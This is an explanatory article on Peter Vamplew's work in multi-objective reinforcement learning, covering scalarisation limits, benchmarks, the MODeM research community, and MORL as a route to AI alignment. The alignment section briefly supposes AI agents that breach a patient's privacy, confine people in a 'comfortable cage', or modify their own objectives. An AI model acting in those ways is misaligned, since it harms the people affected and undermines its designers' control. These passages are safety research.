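# Peter Vamplew and the multi-objective decision-making research community

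## What is multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what did Vamplew contribute to it?

Peter Vamplew is a professor of information technology at Federation University Australia, in Victoria. Since 2008 he has worked on multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which a computer program learns by trial and error to pursue several conflicting goals. On its profile page, *Vamplew, Peter (Prof)*, the university credits him with "a leading role in establishing" the field. This is his employer's description, but his early papers partly support it.

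In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a single number as a reward (a scalar reward). Over many attempts, or episodes, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The best policy earns the highest total reward.

Suppose a commuter wants an app to learn the best way to get to work, and cares about both time and money. A taxi takes 15 minutes and costs $20, a bus takes 40 minutes and costs $3, and a train takes 45 minutes and costs $6. With a scalar reward, the app's designer has to decide before training how many dollars a minute is worth. In MORL, the agent instead receives a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective: (−15, −20) for the taxi and (−40, −3) for the bus. The train is slower and more expensive than the bus, so nobody with only these two concerns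 should take it. The taxi is faster than the bus, but the bus is cheaper. Together they make up the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on in one objective without doing worse in another.

The front does not determine which of the two to take. To choose, the agent needs a utility function, which measures how much a user values a given combination of results. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, and turning a vector into one number this way is called linear scalarisation. A commuter who values her time at 50 cents a minute has a utility function of this kind, and for her the bus (a total cost of $23) is better than the taxi ($27.50). A weighted sum does not work for a commuter who must be at her desk by nine and only after that wants to save money, because her utility drops sharply at one minute past nine and no fixed price per minute can describe that drop. She is using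 a thresholded lexicographic ordering, which means first bringing one objective up to a set level and then maximising the next.

Researchers had most of these ideas before Vamplew entered the field. *Multi-criteria reinforcement learning* (1998), by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, already used thresholds of that sort. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues including Vamplew, White showed in 1982 that with several objectives a policy can do better if it depends on the rewards received so far as well as on the present state. Vamplew's first contribution was a warning about the weighted sum.

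### Where weighted sums fail

Suppose three policies score A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. C is on the Pareto front, because switching to A or B improves one objective but reduces the other to zero. Anyone who wants some of both would pick C. Now combine the objectives into a weighted sum, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on the first and 1 − *w* on the second. A scores *w*, B scores 1 − *w*, and C always scores 0.4. Since *w* and 1 − *w* add up to 1, the larger of them is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C, and an engineer would never find C by trying different weights.

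Weighted sums miss C because it lies below the straight line from A to B, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). They find only points on the outer edge of the set, so they miss any point in a dent (a concave region) in the front. If C had scored (0.6, 0.6), equal weights would have found it.

Optimisation researchers already knew all of this. Das and Dennis had examined the weaknesses of weighted sums in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (1997). Vamplew, John Yearwood, Richard Dazeley and Adam Berry brought the point into MORL, where weighted sums were already common, in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008). They argued that a system should learn a set of policies approximating the whole front, and they supplied three test problems whose fronts were known. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues still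 cite the 2008 paper for the limit in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (2025), but this is not independent credit because Vamplew co-wrote both papers.

This limit matters when the user's utility function is non-linear, the front has a concave region, and the agent must use a deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation. If the user's utility is a weighted sum, as in Hayes and colleagues' example of goods bought and sold at market prices, she loses nothing, because she would never have wanted C.

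That last condition matters because randomness offers a way around the problem. If an agent tosses a coin before each episode and follows A on heads and B on tails, its long-run average is (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. Vamplew and colleagues developed this method for MORL in 2009 and called the results mixture policies. Hayes and colleagues credit them with showing that the policies found by weighted sums are enough to build the whole front once mixing is allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a formal version of this result, in which weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies are random but can miss some when they are deterministic. In the example, however, A, B and every mixture of the two score exactly 0.5 at equal weights, so the weighted sum gives no reason to prefer the even split, and someone still has to choose the mixture.

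Each episode of the coin-toss policy ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), so no single run is a compromise. Whether that is acceptable depends on when one applies the utility function. Suppose the user cares about the worse of the two scores, so that utility is the minimum.

| Policy | Average return | Utility of the average return | Average utility of the returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
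| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin toss is the best policy under scalarised expected returns (SER), which averages the vector return **R** over many runs and then applies the utility function, giving *u*(E[**R**]). It is as bad as any policy under expected scalarised returns (ESR), which applies the utility function to each run and then averages, giving E[*u*(**R**)]. The two always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, so ordinary RL does not need the distinction.

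A commuter whose employer tolerates the odd late arrival can judge a route by its average, so SER suits her. If the employer fines her for each late arrival, she needs ESR. Medical patients also need ESR, since each cares about her own outcome and not the mean over all patients. In some cases nobody should randomise at all, and there the 2008 warning holds in full. Hayes and colleagues mention a reservoir, where a policy with some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below is unacceptable however well it does otherwise.

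The weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, is still widely used. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear scalarisations as "by far the most popular" for problems with several objectives, and Shah and Jeewa, in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), were still documenting how poorly scalarisation functions can approximate a Pareto front. The weighted sum persists partly because it is convenient. It turns a multi-objective problem into a single-objective one, so every standard RL algorithm applies.

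### Deep Sea Treasure

The field also lacked agreed tests. In 2011 Vamplew, Dazeley, Berry, Rustam Issabekov and Evan Dekker published a paper on how to evaluate MORL algorithms, which it divided into two classes. A single-policy algorithm takes the user's preferences in advance and learns one policy to match. A multi-policy algorithm learns a set of policies from which the user chooses later. The paper proposed separate measures and procedures for each class, because the first should be judged by how well its policy serves the stated preferences and the second by how much of the Pareto front its set covers. It also described a suite of benchmark problems with known Pareto fronts, which let researchers compare an algorithm's results with the correct answer as well as with other algorithms' results.

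Deep Sea Treasure is the problem from that suite that became widely used. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a small grid and moves up, down, left or right. Each step takes one unit of time. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more valuable ones are further away. In the original version they are worth 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. Reaching any treasure ends the episode. The two objectives are treasure and time, and the Pareto front has ten points, one for the shortest route to each treasure.

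Those values make the front concave, so a weighted sum finds only its two ends. The submarine either takes the nearest treasure or goes all the way to the richest, and no weighting sends it to one in between. Felten, Talbi and Danoy chose the concave version for this reason in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023). In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), Reymond and colleagues tried three algorithms on the task. Their own recovered all ten points, and one of the others found only the extremes.

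However, results for "Deep Sea Treasure" are not all comparable. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a second set of treasure values, from 0.7 to 23.7, that makes the front convex, and several papers use this set. That version lacks the difficulty Vamplew warned about, and a method built on weighted sums can do well on it.

The task is also very easy by present standards. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (2021), Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues counted about 60 positions that the submarine can occupy. With four moves in each, an agent can store all the information it needs in a table of about 240 entries. They also proved that bumping into a wall or running out of time never helps, which shrinks the search further. Their replacement adds fuel as a third objective and lets the submarine accelerate, which gives at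 most 355,740 combinations of state and action.

Researchers kept using the original anyway. In 2023 Felten, Alegre and colleagues described MO-Gymnasium, which they released as a collection of more than 20 test problems, in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The collection includes Deep Sea Treasure and credits the 2011 paper. Vamplew had tried to set up a shared collection, MORL-Glue, in 2017, but Felten and colleagues report that few people adopted it because it ran in Java and dealt with small table-based problems when the community had moved to Python and neural networks. Three of the algorithms in their toolkit accept a non-linear utility function and the rest assume a linear one, which gives a rough idea of how far the field has moved past weighted sums.

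Deep Sea Treasure was still in use at the end of 2025, when *LacaDM* (2025) included it among 16 test environments for a new method. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) names it as a common benchmark but criticises game tasks of this kind as too limited and too hard to customise. *MO-Playground* (2026) offers simulations that are modelled on real robots and run in parallel on graphics processors. Deep Sea Treasure remains a quick check that a method can find the hidden points, but success on it is little evidence of how the method will perform on harder problems.

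### What goes wrong with non-linear utility

If weighted sums miss good policies, the obvious alternative is a non-linear utility function, and much of Vamplew's recent technical work concerns the problems this causes. The usual approach adapts Q-learning, a standard RL method in which the agent estimates the future reward that follows each action in each state. In MORL each estimate is a vector, and the agent applies the utility function to these vectors to choose an action. Each estimate averages the rewards that followed the action in the past, and this average vector can mislead the agent when it chooses.

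Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues call the problem value function interference in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024, revised in April 2026). Their example has three objectives, and utility equals twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chance. Either way the utility is 14 − 5 = 9. A second action always yields (8, −3, −3), with a lower utility of 16 − 9 = 7. But the agent stores the first action's average, (7, −3, −3), whose utility is only 5, so it prefers the second action. That choice is correct for a user who cares about average returns (SER) but wrong for one who cares about each run (ESR).

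The researchers ran this test 100 times for each combination of settings, with 500 episodes per run. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, all runs but one settled on the wrong action for ESR. Only very high learning rates avoided the error, because they make the agent's average depend mostly on the latest outcome. Such rates are unlikely to work on harder problems that involve randomness.

More surprisingly, the same thing can happen in an environment with no randomness. If two different actions in a later state lead to the two outcomes worth 9, the agent is indifferent between them, and Q-learning normally breaks such ties at random. From the earlier state, the path to that later state therefore again averages out at (7, −3, −3), and the agent chooses an outcome worth 7 instead. This cannot happen with scalar rewards, because two equally good actions then have the same expected reward. Under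 a weighted sum, random tie-breaking does not change the best choice either, because any average of two equally good vectors is as good as they are.

A simple fix is to break ties the same way every time. Always taking the lower-numbered action cut the number of wrong final policies by 1,493, almost 30% of all runs. Some of that could have been luck, since the correct first move also had the lower number, so the researchers tried the opposite rule, which still removed 1,385 errors. Under some settings the agent still went wrong in every run. The researchers suspect a second cause: the action the agent rates best keeps changing during learning, which mixes the averages just as random tie-breaking does.

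When Vamplew and colleagues lowered a reward that followed one of the tied actions by 0.0001, nearly all runs gave the right result. So in this small example, the failure in a deterministic environment depends on an exact or extremely close tie. They expect more trouble in deep RL, where neural networks produce noisy estimates and the preferred action changes very often, but all their experiments used small tables.

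The same paper deals with Q-learning's well-known tendency to overestimate values. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but a threshold may not. Ding and colleagues describe a choice between (10, 5) and (8.5, 6), where the first number must meet a threshold that 8.5 narrowly misses, and missing it reduces utility by 100 points. An overestimate of 0.5 puts the second option over the threshold, so the agent chooses it expecting a utility of 6 and gets −94, when the first option would have given 5. In simulations on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, Vamplew and colleagues found that a thresholded agent made more mistakes as the common error grew, until almost every choice was wrong, while an agent using a weighted sum made none. This result favours linear scalarisation, although Vamplew is its best-known critic in the field.

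They suggest two remedies. The agent could learn the whole distribution of possible vectors instead of the average, and then compute the expected utility correctly. Or it could use a method by Cai and colleagues that converts the accumulated vector into a scalar reward at each step. The second remedy eliminates interference but loses some of the benefits of using vectors, such as learning several policies at once and explaining a decision objective by objective.

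Another difficulty is that an agent may still need to receive rewards after training ends. Vamplew and Foale's *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) starts from White's old observation that the right action may depend on rewards already received. Suppose an agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance, then chooses between the same two rewards. Utility is again the lower of the two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. An agent that sees only its present state guesses wrong half the time and averages 2.

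MORL researchers solve this by adding the running total of rewards to what the agent observes. Vamplew and Foale point out that the agent must then keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, which they say the literature had missed. An ordinary RL agent with a fixed policy and a static environment needs no rewards at that stage. The requirement is easy to meet in a video game, but if a robot learned to fold clothes in a laboratory full of motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras, its owner would have to install the same equipment at home. The requirement does not apply to some problems, including those where all rewards come at the very end.

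Their note has no experiments. Its worked examples are enough to make the logical point, but they don't show how often the problem will arise in practice. To replace the missing reward signal, they propose a reward model, a program trained to predict the reward from what the agent sees and does. But in the example above, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent couldn't tell which reward it had actually received, and its average utility would fall back to 2. If there is also a safe route that always gives (3, 3), the agent should now take it, although it would have been right to refuse it if it could see the true rewards. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise designers who know that rewards will be unavailable later to train the agent on the model's predictions from the start.

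## How was the research community built, and what was Vamplew's part in it?

Vamplew wrote his 2008 and 2011 papers with colleagues and students in Australia. His first major project with European researchers was *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2013). Diederik Roijers, then a doctoral student in Amsterdam, was its first author and Vamplew its second, followed by Roijers's supervisor Shimon Whiteson and Vamplew's colleague Richard Dazeley.

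### The 2013 survey

By 2013 there were many methods for problems with several objectives, but few papers explained when anyone needed one. Roijers and his co-authors described three situations in which an engineer can't simply use a weighted sum and ordinary RL. In the first, nobody knows the weights yet. For example, a delivery company may have to train its agent before it knows next month's fuel price. In the second, which they called decision support, the user can't put her preferences into a formula but could choose from a list of finished options. In the third, the user knows her formula but it is non-linear, so the rewards no longer add up step by step as ordinary RL requires.

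They then classified problems by whether the user needs one policy or a set to choose from, whether the user's utility function is a weighted sum, and whether the policy may choose actions at random. Together, these three factors determine what an algorithm has to find.

| Utility function | Policies allowed | If one policy is enough | If the user needs a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Any | One deterministic policy | Every policy that is best for some weights |
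| Non-linear | Deterministic only | One deterministic policy, which may depend on past rewards | The Pareto front |
| Non-linear | Random as well | A mixture of deterministic policies | Every policy that is best for some weights, for the user to mix |

The last row relies on mixture policies, so it holds only for users who care about average results.

The classification helped researchers compare work that had seemed to address the same problem. Without it, a reader could easily miss that two papers on "multi-objective" learning had different aims.

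Researchers also used the survey for teaching. Whiteson and Roijers (2016) based *Multi-Objective Planning*, an afternoon tutorial at a planning conference, on it, and Hayes and colleagues recommend it as the more technical text to read after their own guide. *1st CfP*, a call for papers that Mannion (2020) sent to a mailing list, calls the survey "seminal", but he sent it on behalf of four editors, three of whom had written the survey. Roijers and Whiteson later wrote a book on the subject, *Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2017), without Vamplew.

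### Journals, software and a workshop that probably never met

In 2017 Vamplew edited a special issue on MORL for the journal *Neurocomputing* with Madalina Drugan, Marco Wiering and Madhu Chetty. The same year he was first author of the paper on MORL-Glue, and his co-authors included Roijers and Luisa Zintgraf. MORL-Glue extended RL-Glue, software that let any agent run on any test problem, to pass vectors of rewards as well as single numbers. It never became as widely used as MO-Gymnasium later did.

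Researchers also tried to start a regular meeting. In December 2016, Roijers (2016, *CfP*) invited papers for a workshop on Multi-Objective Decision Making (MODeM) at AAMAS 2017, an autonomous-agents conference in São Paulo. He wanted to bring agent researchers together with specialists in evolutionary optimisation, multi-criteria decision-making and social choice, who had long worked on related problems. The MCDM Society (2017), an international society for multi-criteria decision-making, endorsed the workshop and named six organisers: Roijers, Dazeley, Vamplew, Kyle Hollins Wray, Zintgraf and Ann Nowé.

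The planned MODeM workshop probably never took place. The conference's list, *Accepted Workshops* (2017), has 18 entries but not MODeM. The society's page dates from 3 March, two months before the conference, so it shows only that the workshop was planned. Later organisers also counted the 2021 workshop as the first.

That workshop grew out of a journal issue. In June 2020 Roijers, Vamplew, Dazeley and Patrick Mannion of Galway invited papers on multi-objective decision-making for *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, and announced an online workshop to support the issue. The journal's *Call for Papers* lists the same four as guest editors. The finished collection, *Multi-Objective Decision Making (MODeM)*, has 12 articles. One, by Reymond and colleagues, is about learning with non-linear utility functions and has the same title as a paper they gave at the workshop.

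### MODeM from 2021 to 2026

Conor Hayes of Galway, Mannion and Vamplew organised the 2021 workshop and edited its proceedings. The workshop ran for three days on the chat platform Discord. MODeM 2021's *Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop* (2021) lists ten submissions and nine papers in the programme, five of which had an author in Brussels or Galway.

Vamplew co-wrote one of the nine, a position paper by Mannion, Heintz and colleagues called *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*. Part of it deals with how to set rewards when there is no natural measure of success. For example, if a self-driving car hits street furniture, any choice of penalty, whether 10, 100 or a million, is arbitrary. Mannion and colleagues suggest recording only whether each kind of event occurred, as a 1 or a 0, and using a separate utility function to specify how bad it was. A designer still has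 to choose that function, but can change it without redefining the rewards.

| Year | Place | Organisers | Vamplew's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | São Paulo (planned) | Roijers, Dazeley, Vamplew, Wray, Zintgraf, Nowé | Organiser |
| 2021 | Online | Hayes, Mannion, Vamplew | Organiser and proceedings editor |
| 2023 | Kraków | Rădulescu, Mannion, Vamplew, Roijers, Hayes | Organiser |
| 2024 | Santiago de Compostela | Mannion, Rădulescu, Röpke, Libin | Adviser and reviewer |
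| 2025 | Bologna | Libin, Mannion, Rădulescu, Röpke | Adviser |
| 2026 | Bremen | Azmani, Dixit, Libin, Rădulescu | Adviser |

From 2023 the workshop met alongside ECAI, the European conference on AI. Mannion (2023), in *2nd CfP*, named Vamplew as one of that year's five organisers, but Vamplew has since been an adviser. Roxana Rădulescu, who works in Utrecht and Brussels, sent out the calls for the 2025 and 2026 meetings, *Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop (MODeM 2025) at ECAI 2025* (2025) and *MODeM 2026 at IJCAI-ECAI* (2026). Both list Vamplew on the senior advisory committee. By 2026 Mannion was also on that committee, and three of the four organisers had posts in Brussels.

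By 2024 the community's workshop was attracting people well beyond the groups that started it. MODeM 2024's *Multi-Objective Decision Making Workshop at ECAI 2024* (2024) reports 26 submissions and lists 23 accepted papers. Seven of the 23 had an author at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel or in Galway. The other sixteen included papers on radiotherapy, bus drivers' shifts and playlists that several people edit together. None of the 23 had an author at an Australian university. The workshop accepted nearly nine in ten submissions, so it served more to bring researchers together than to select for quality.

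### What the practical guide teaches

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in April 2022. It has 18 authors, with Hayes and Rădulescu as joint first authors and Roijers last. Vamplew is seventeenth, but his position means little because most of the list is alphabetical.

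The guide is for people who know ordinary RL, and it starts from their likely habit of tuning rewards by trial and error. For example, an engineer who wants an agent to run a water reservoir might set a large penalty for floods, a reward for generating electricity and a smaller penalty for leaving farmers short of water. She trains the agent, watches what it does, then changes the numbers and retrains it until the behaviour looks acceptable.

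Hayes and colleagues object that she has tried only a few of the possible reward functions, so the policy she accepts may be far from the best one. She also can't predict what changing a reward will do, since doubling the reward for electricity won't necessarily double the output. By guessing at numbers, she has decided how much flood risk to accept in return for irrigation, which is a decision for a government. If the government changes its mind, she has to train the agent again.

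A single reward number also makes an agent's choices hard to explain. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. An agent with a scalar reward can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by, say, 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

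As evidence, Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first study's. However, a longer search through scalar rewards might have found some of those better policies too.

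They instead recommend the utility-based approach, which starts from what users value and how they will use the policy. A practitioner first learns what she can about the user's utility function, then decides which kinds of policy are allowable. She uses both to work out what the algorithm has to find, and only then picks one. If the algorithm produces several policies, she also needs a way for the user to choose among them.

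Wind farms are another of the guide's examples. Running turbines harder produces more power but wears them out sooner, and engineers can't yet reliably predict what a given load will cost in future repairs. The operator therefore wants more power and less wear, but doesn't know how much wear a given gain in power is worth. According to the table above, she needs the Pareto front if her utility might be non-linear and she wants a deterministic controller. The practitioner needs an algorithm that learns a set of control strategies, so that the operator can choose one after seeing how much power and wear each produces. Many engineers instead fix a weighted sum of power and load in advance.

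The guide also adds three situations to the survey's three. In the new ones, the user's preferences change over time, the agent learns them by asking questions as it goes, or the user later reviews the chosen policy and adjusts it.

This approach is more the work of Roijers and the Brussels group than of Vamplew. He did not co-write the book in which Roijers and Whiteson set it out, or *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to systems with several agents, where the users may also disagree with one another.

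### Bringing utility into single-objective learning

Vamplew was, however, the first author of *Utility-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024, with Foale, Hayes and others), which extended the approach to ordinary RL. The paper proposes that even an agent with a single reward should keep that reward separate from the user's utility function.

For example, suppose a courier can take a job that always pays $10 or one that pays either $25 or nothing with equal chance. An ordinary RL agent would choose the second, because it averages $12.50. But if she needs $8 for the fare home, the first job always covers it and the second covers it only half the time. Applying her utility function to the average would hide this difference, because $12.50 also covers the fare, so the agent has to apply the function to each outcome separately (ESR).

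Vamplew and colleagues expect that the agent could take account of risk, as in the courier's case, and avoid policies that are good on average but occasionally disastrous. It could also learn several policies when the designer isn't sure what the user wants. A designer normally decides before training how much less later rewards should count than earlier ones, but an agent could learn policies for several of these discount rates and let the user choose.

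Work on risk aversion here dates back at least to 1972, when Howard and Matheson published on risk-sensitive Markov decision processes, the mathematical model behind RL. Vamplew and colleagues add a single framework for problems that researchers had treated separately. The framework also brings the complications of non-linear utility into ordinary RL. With one job left and nothing earned, the courier should take the sure $10, but if she already has her fare, she can gamble. So this agent, too, has to remember past rewards.

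### Who worked with Vamplew

Dazeley has worked with Vamplew the longest, on the 2008 paper, the survey, the special issue, the guide and the 2024 paper. In 2018 he moved from Federation University to Deakin University, also in Victoria. Cameron Foale is still at Federation. He did not work on the guide, but he was second author of the 2024 paper and wrote the 2026 note on rewards after deployment with Vamplew. Both men also co-wrote *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) with Vamplew and Hayes.

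The three Australians also share a research group. Vamplew co-founded the Federation Learning Agents Group and now co-leads its successor, the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective. According to Federation University, the group became the Collective as members joined from other universities and its interests shifted. A second university page, *Professor Peter Vamplew*, lists his grants. Those for this work are small. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave him, Foale and Dazeley $126,500 for MORL research on AI safety from 2023 to 2026, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative added $12,500 for software. Australia's defence science agency had earlier funded three projects on learning with multiple objectives, including one on inferring an adversary's intentions, for a total of about $162,000. The two largest grants on the list, each of at least $1 million, were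 for workplace wellbeing and crop research.

Roijers is Vamplew's longest-standing European collaborator. After the survey, the two planned the 2017 workshop, edited the special issue and organised the 2023 workshop, and they co-authored the guide and the 2024 paper. Vamplew's documented work with Mannion and Hayes starts in 2020 and 2021 and includes workshops and papers. Rădulescu worked with him on the guide, the 2023 workshop and the 2024 paper. All four also co-authored his 2022 reply to the claim that a scalar reward is enough.

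The direct links between Vamplew and Nowé, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, are the 2017 workshop plan, their seats on MODeM's advisory committee, and the guide, which they wrote with 16 others. She did not co-author the reply or the 2024 paper. Vamplew has worked much more with her group, mainly through Roijers and Rădulescu, than with her.

### Did Vamplew play a leading role?

Federation University's claim that Vamplew played "a leading role" in establishing the field is accurate if it means he was one of several leaders. He was early to the field, co-wrote the survey, helped edit both journal issues, and organised the first two MODeM workshops that took place. Deakin University's *Professor Richard Dazeley* calls Dazeley "one of the founding researchers of MORL". Both descriptions come from employers, but they are compatible, since the two men worked together on most of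 the early projects.

Much of the later work came from Europe, which neither university mentions. Six of the guide's 18 authors gave affiliations in Brussels, three in Galway and two in Australia. Researchers in Brussels, Galway and Utrecht have run MODeM since 2024, with a colleague from Oregon joining in 2026. Vamplew did not co-write the book or the multi-agent survey, and others built the software that people now use. He contributed most in the field's early years and to the first workshops, and the European groups have done more since then to keep the community going.

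The field they built is still small. Vamplew's group estimated in 2022 that MORL made up less than 1% of RL research. The figure is rough, because it depends on which papers one counts, and the group had an interest in showing that the subject was neglected. But it is consistent with submissions to the MODeM workshop, which rose from ten in 2021 to 26 in 2024, even though the workshop also accepts papers on planning, scheduling and game theory.

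## Why does Vamplew call alignment a multi-objective problem, and who took up the idea?

In 2018 Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale, Sally Firmin and Jane Mummery published *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. They took the old objection to weighted sums and applied it to alignment, which means making an AI system behave in accordance with human interests and values.

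Their argument starts from the rules people have proposed for governing AI systems. These rules come from ethics, law, safety engineering and social norms, and all of them require trade-offs. A nurse, for example, has a duty to help a patient and also to respect her refusal. A driver may have to cross a solid line to give a cyclist room. An engineer wants a robot to finish its job without breaking anything.

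A textbook AI agent maximises expected utility, which is a single number. Designers commonly get that number from a weighted sum of separate utilities, but this can miss a good compromise between them. Vamplew and his co-authors conclude that an agent should keep the utilities separate in a vector and choose among its options with a non-linear rule.

### The care robot

Their example is a care robot that has to balance a patient's compliance with treatment against her autonomy. Suppose she refuses a tablet and the robot can respond in three ways. The scores below are illustrative.

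| Response | Compliance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 1 | 10 |
| Explain the risk and ask again later | 4 | 6 |
| Switch off her television until she takes it | 10 | 1 |

With equal weights, the first and last responses score 5.5 each and the middle one scores 5. More weight on compliance favours switching off the television, and more weight on autonomy favours giving up at once, so no weighting selects the middle response. A thresholded lexicographic ordering can select it if the designer requires an autonomy score of at least 5. That rules out switching off the television, and the robot picks the remaining response with the higher compliance score, which is to explain the risk and ask again later.

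The paper applies the same approach to other problems. For fairness, each person affected can have a separate entry in the vector, and the agent can choose the option that is best for whoever does worst. Summing the entries would let a large gain for one person offset a severe loss for another. To keep an agent's impact low, the designer can make side effects a separate objective, with a threshold the agent must meet before it pursues its task. Thresholds also limit maximisation, because an agent gains nothing by pushing an objective past the required level. If laws or people's values change, an agent that has learned several policies can switch to another one without learning from scratch.

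### Does the example defeat scalar utility?

Benjamin Smith, Roland Pihlakas and Robert Klassert discussed the 2018 argument in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay they posted on an AI safety forum in 2021. In the comments, a reader asked whether multi-objective RL was just ordinary RL with a more complicated objective. If the agent computes a vector and then applies a function to it, the function outputs a single number, which the agent maximises.

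For a one-off choice, the reader is right. If we subtract 100 from the compliance score whenever autonomy is below 5, the three responses score 1, 4 and −90, and the robot again explains and asks later. Any consistent ranking of a finite list of options can be written as numbers, with the highest for the best option. The care robot example therefore shows that weighted sums can fail, but not that scalar utility can. Tasks with many steps are harder, because a penalty like this may not break down into rewards that add up step by step. There are theorems about which goals scalar rewards can express.

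Vamplew and his co-authors reply that, in practice, separate components are easier to specify, reuse and adjust, which is a more modest claim than the paper's title suggests but easier to defend. If the hospital decides to give patients more say, an engineer can raise the threshold from 5 to 7 without changing anything else. She can also use the same measure of autonomy in a robot that helps patients walk. The forum reader similarly argued that a person can inspect the vector, and can change the rule while the agent is running, neither of which is possible with a single objective.

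Keeping the objectives separate does not help with an objective that nobody thought of. Suppose the robot phones the patient's daughter whenever the patient refuses a tablet. It might score well on both compliance and autonomy, but no threshold on either would protect the patient's privacy. Smith and colleagues hope that with a long list of objectives, each one would guard against the excesses of the others. For example, an AI that pursued only human happiness might confine people in a comfortable cage, and an objective for autonomy would count against that. But they say this depends on designers identifying all the fundamental objectives. They also warn that more objectives could make an agent's behaviour harder to predict, and that an agent with strongly conflicting objectives might have an incentive to modify or remove some of them.

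A badly chosen threshold causes trouble too. If it is set at 7, only accepting the refusal passes, so the patient goes without her tablet. At 1, every response passes and the robot switches off the television. The right level probably also depends on whether the tablet is a vitamin or a heart drug. If no option reaches the threshold, the rule compares options on autonomy alone and uses compliance only to break ties. It would then rank a response with 4.1 for autonomy and 1 for compliance above one with 4 and 9, which hardly anyone would want.

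### Uptake in AI safety

Some of the later work connected to the 2018 paper is Vamplew's own, some is by other people who cite him, and some reaches a similar view from a different starting point.

His own main follow-up was *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), with Foale, Dazeley and Adam Bignold. Its agents receive one reward for performance and another for alignment, which penalises unwanted changes to their surroundings. The most successful rule in the paper is a thresholded lexicographic ordering that puts alignment first. In Federation University's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024), Vamplew explains the aim using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which shouldn't throw the furniture out of the window to make cleaning easier but may move a chair if it puts it back.

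Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested this rule against four alternatives in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* and presented the results at MODeM 2021. They doubted that a designer could always name the right threshold in advance. They also thought it odd to give an objective high priority up to some level and none above it. Their alternatives replace the threshold with a smooth function that counts losses more heavily than gains. The most successful one turns a gain of *x* into ln(*x* + 1) and a loss of *x* into 1 − e^*x*, then adds the results for all objectives. A gain of 3 counts as about 1.4 and a loss of 3 as about −19.

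They used four small grid tasks from Vamplew's 2021 paper. In one, the agent carries bottles that break if it drops them. Another is the same except that the agent can pick dropped bottles up again. In a third, it can take a short cut through two doors but pays a penalty for leaving a door open. The last is a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which it has to move a box without pushing it irretrievably into a corner. Smith and colleagues ran each task in its original form and in eight variants, with either the performance or the alignment reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. These are the average scores in the original tasks over 5,000 episodes of training:

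| Task | Vamplew's threshold rule | Smooth function | Best of the five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 2.55 | 5.57 | 5.57 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 26.40 | 27.44 | 29.55 |
| Doors | 4.51 | 4.31 | 8.63 |
| Sokoban | 10.91 | 11.06 | 11.06 |

The smooth function beat the threshold rule in 23 of the 36 combinations of task and scale. It did best with breakable bottles, where it won seven of nine. But when the alignment reward was 100 times larger, it lost on three of the four tasks, and in Sokoban it scored 2.97 against the threshold rule's 10.67. The function is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, so a designer who replaces the threshold still has to choose numbers carefully.

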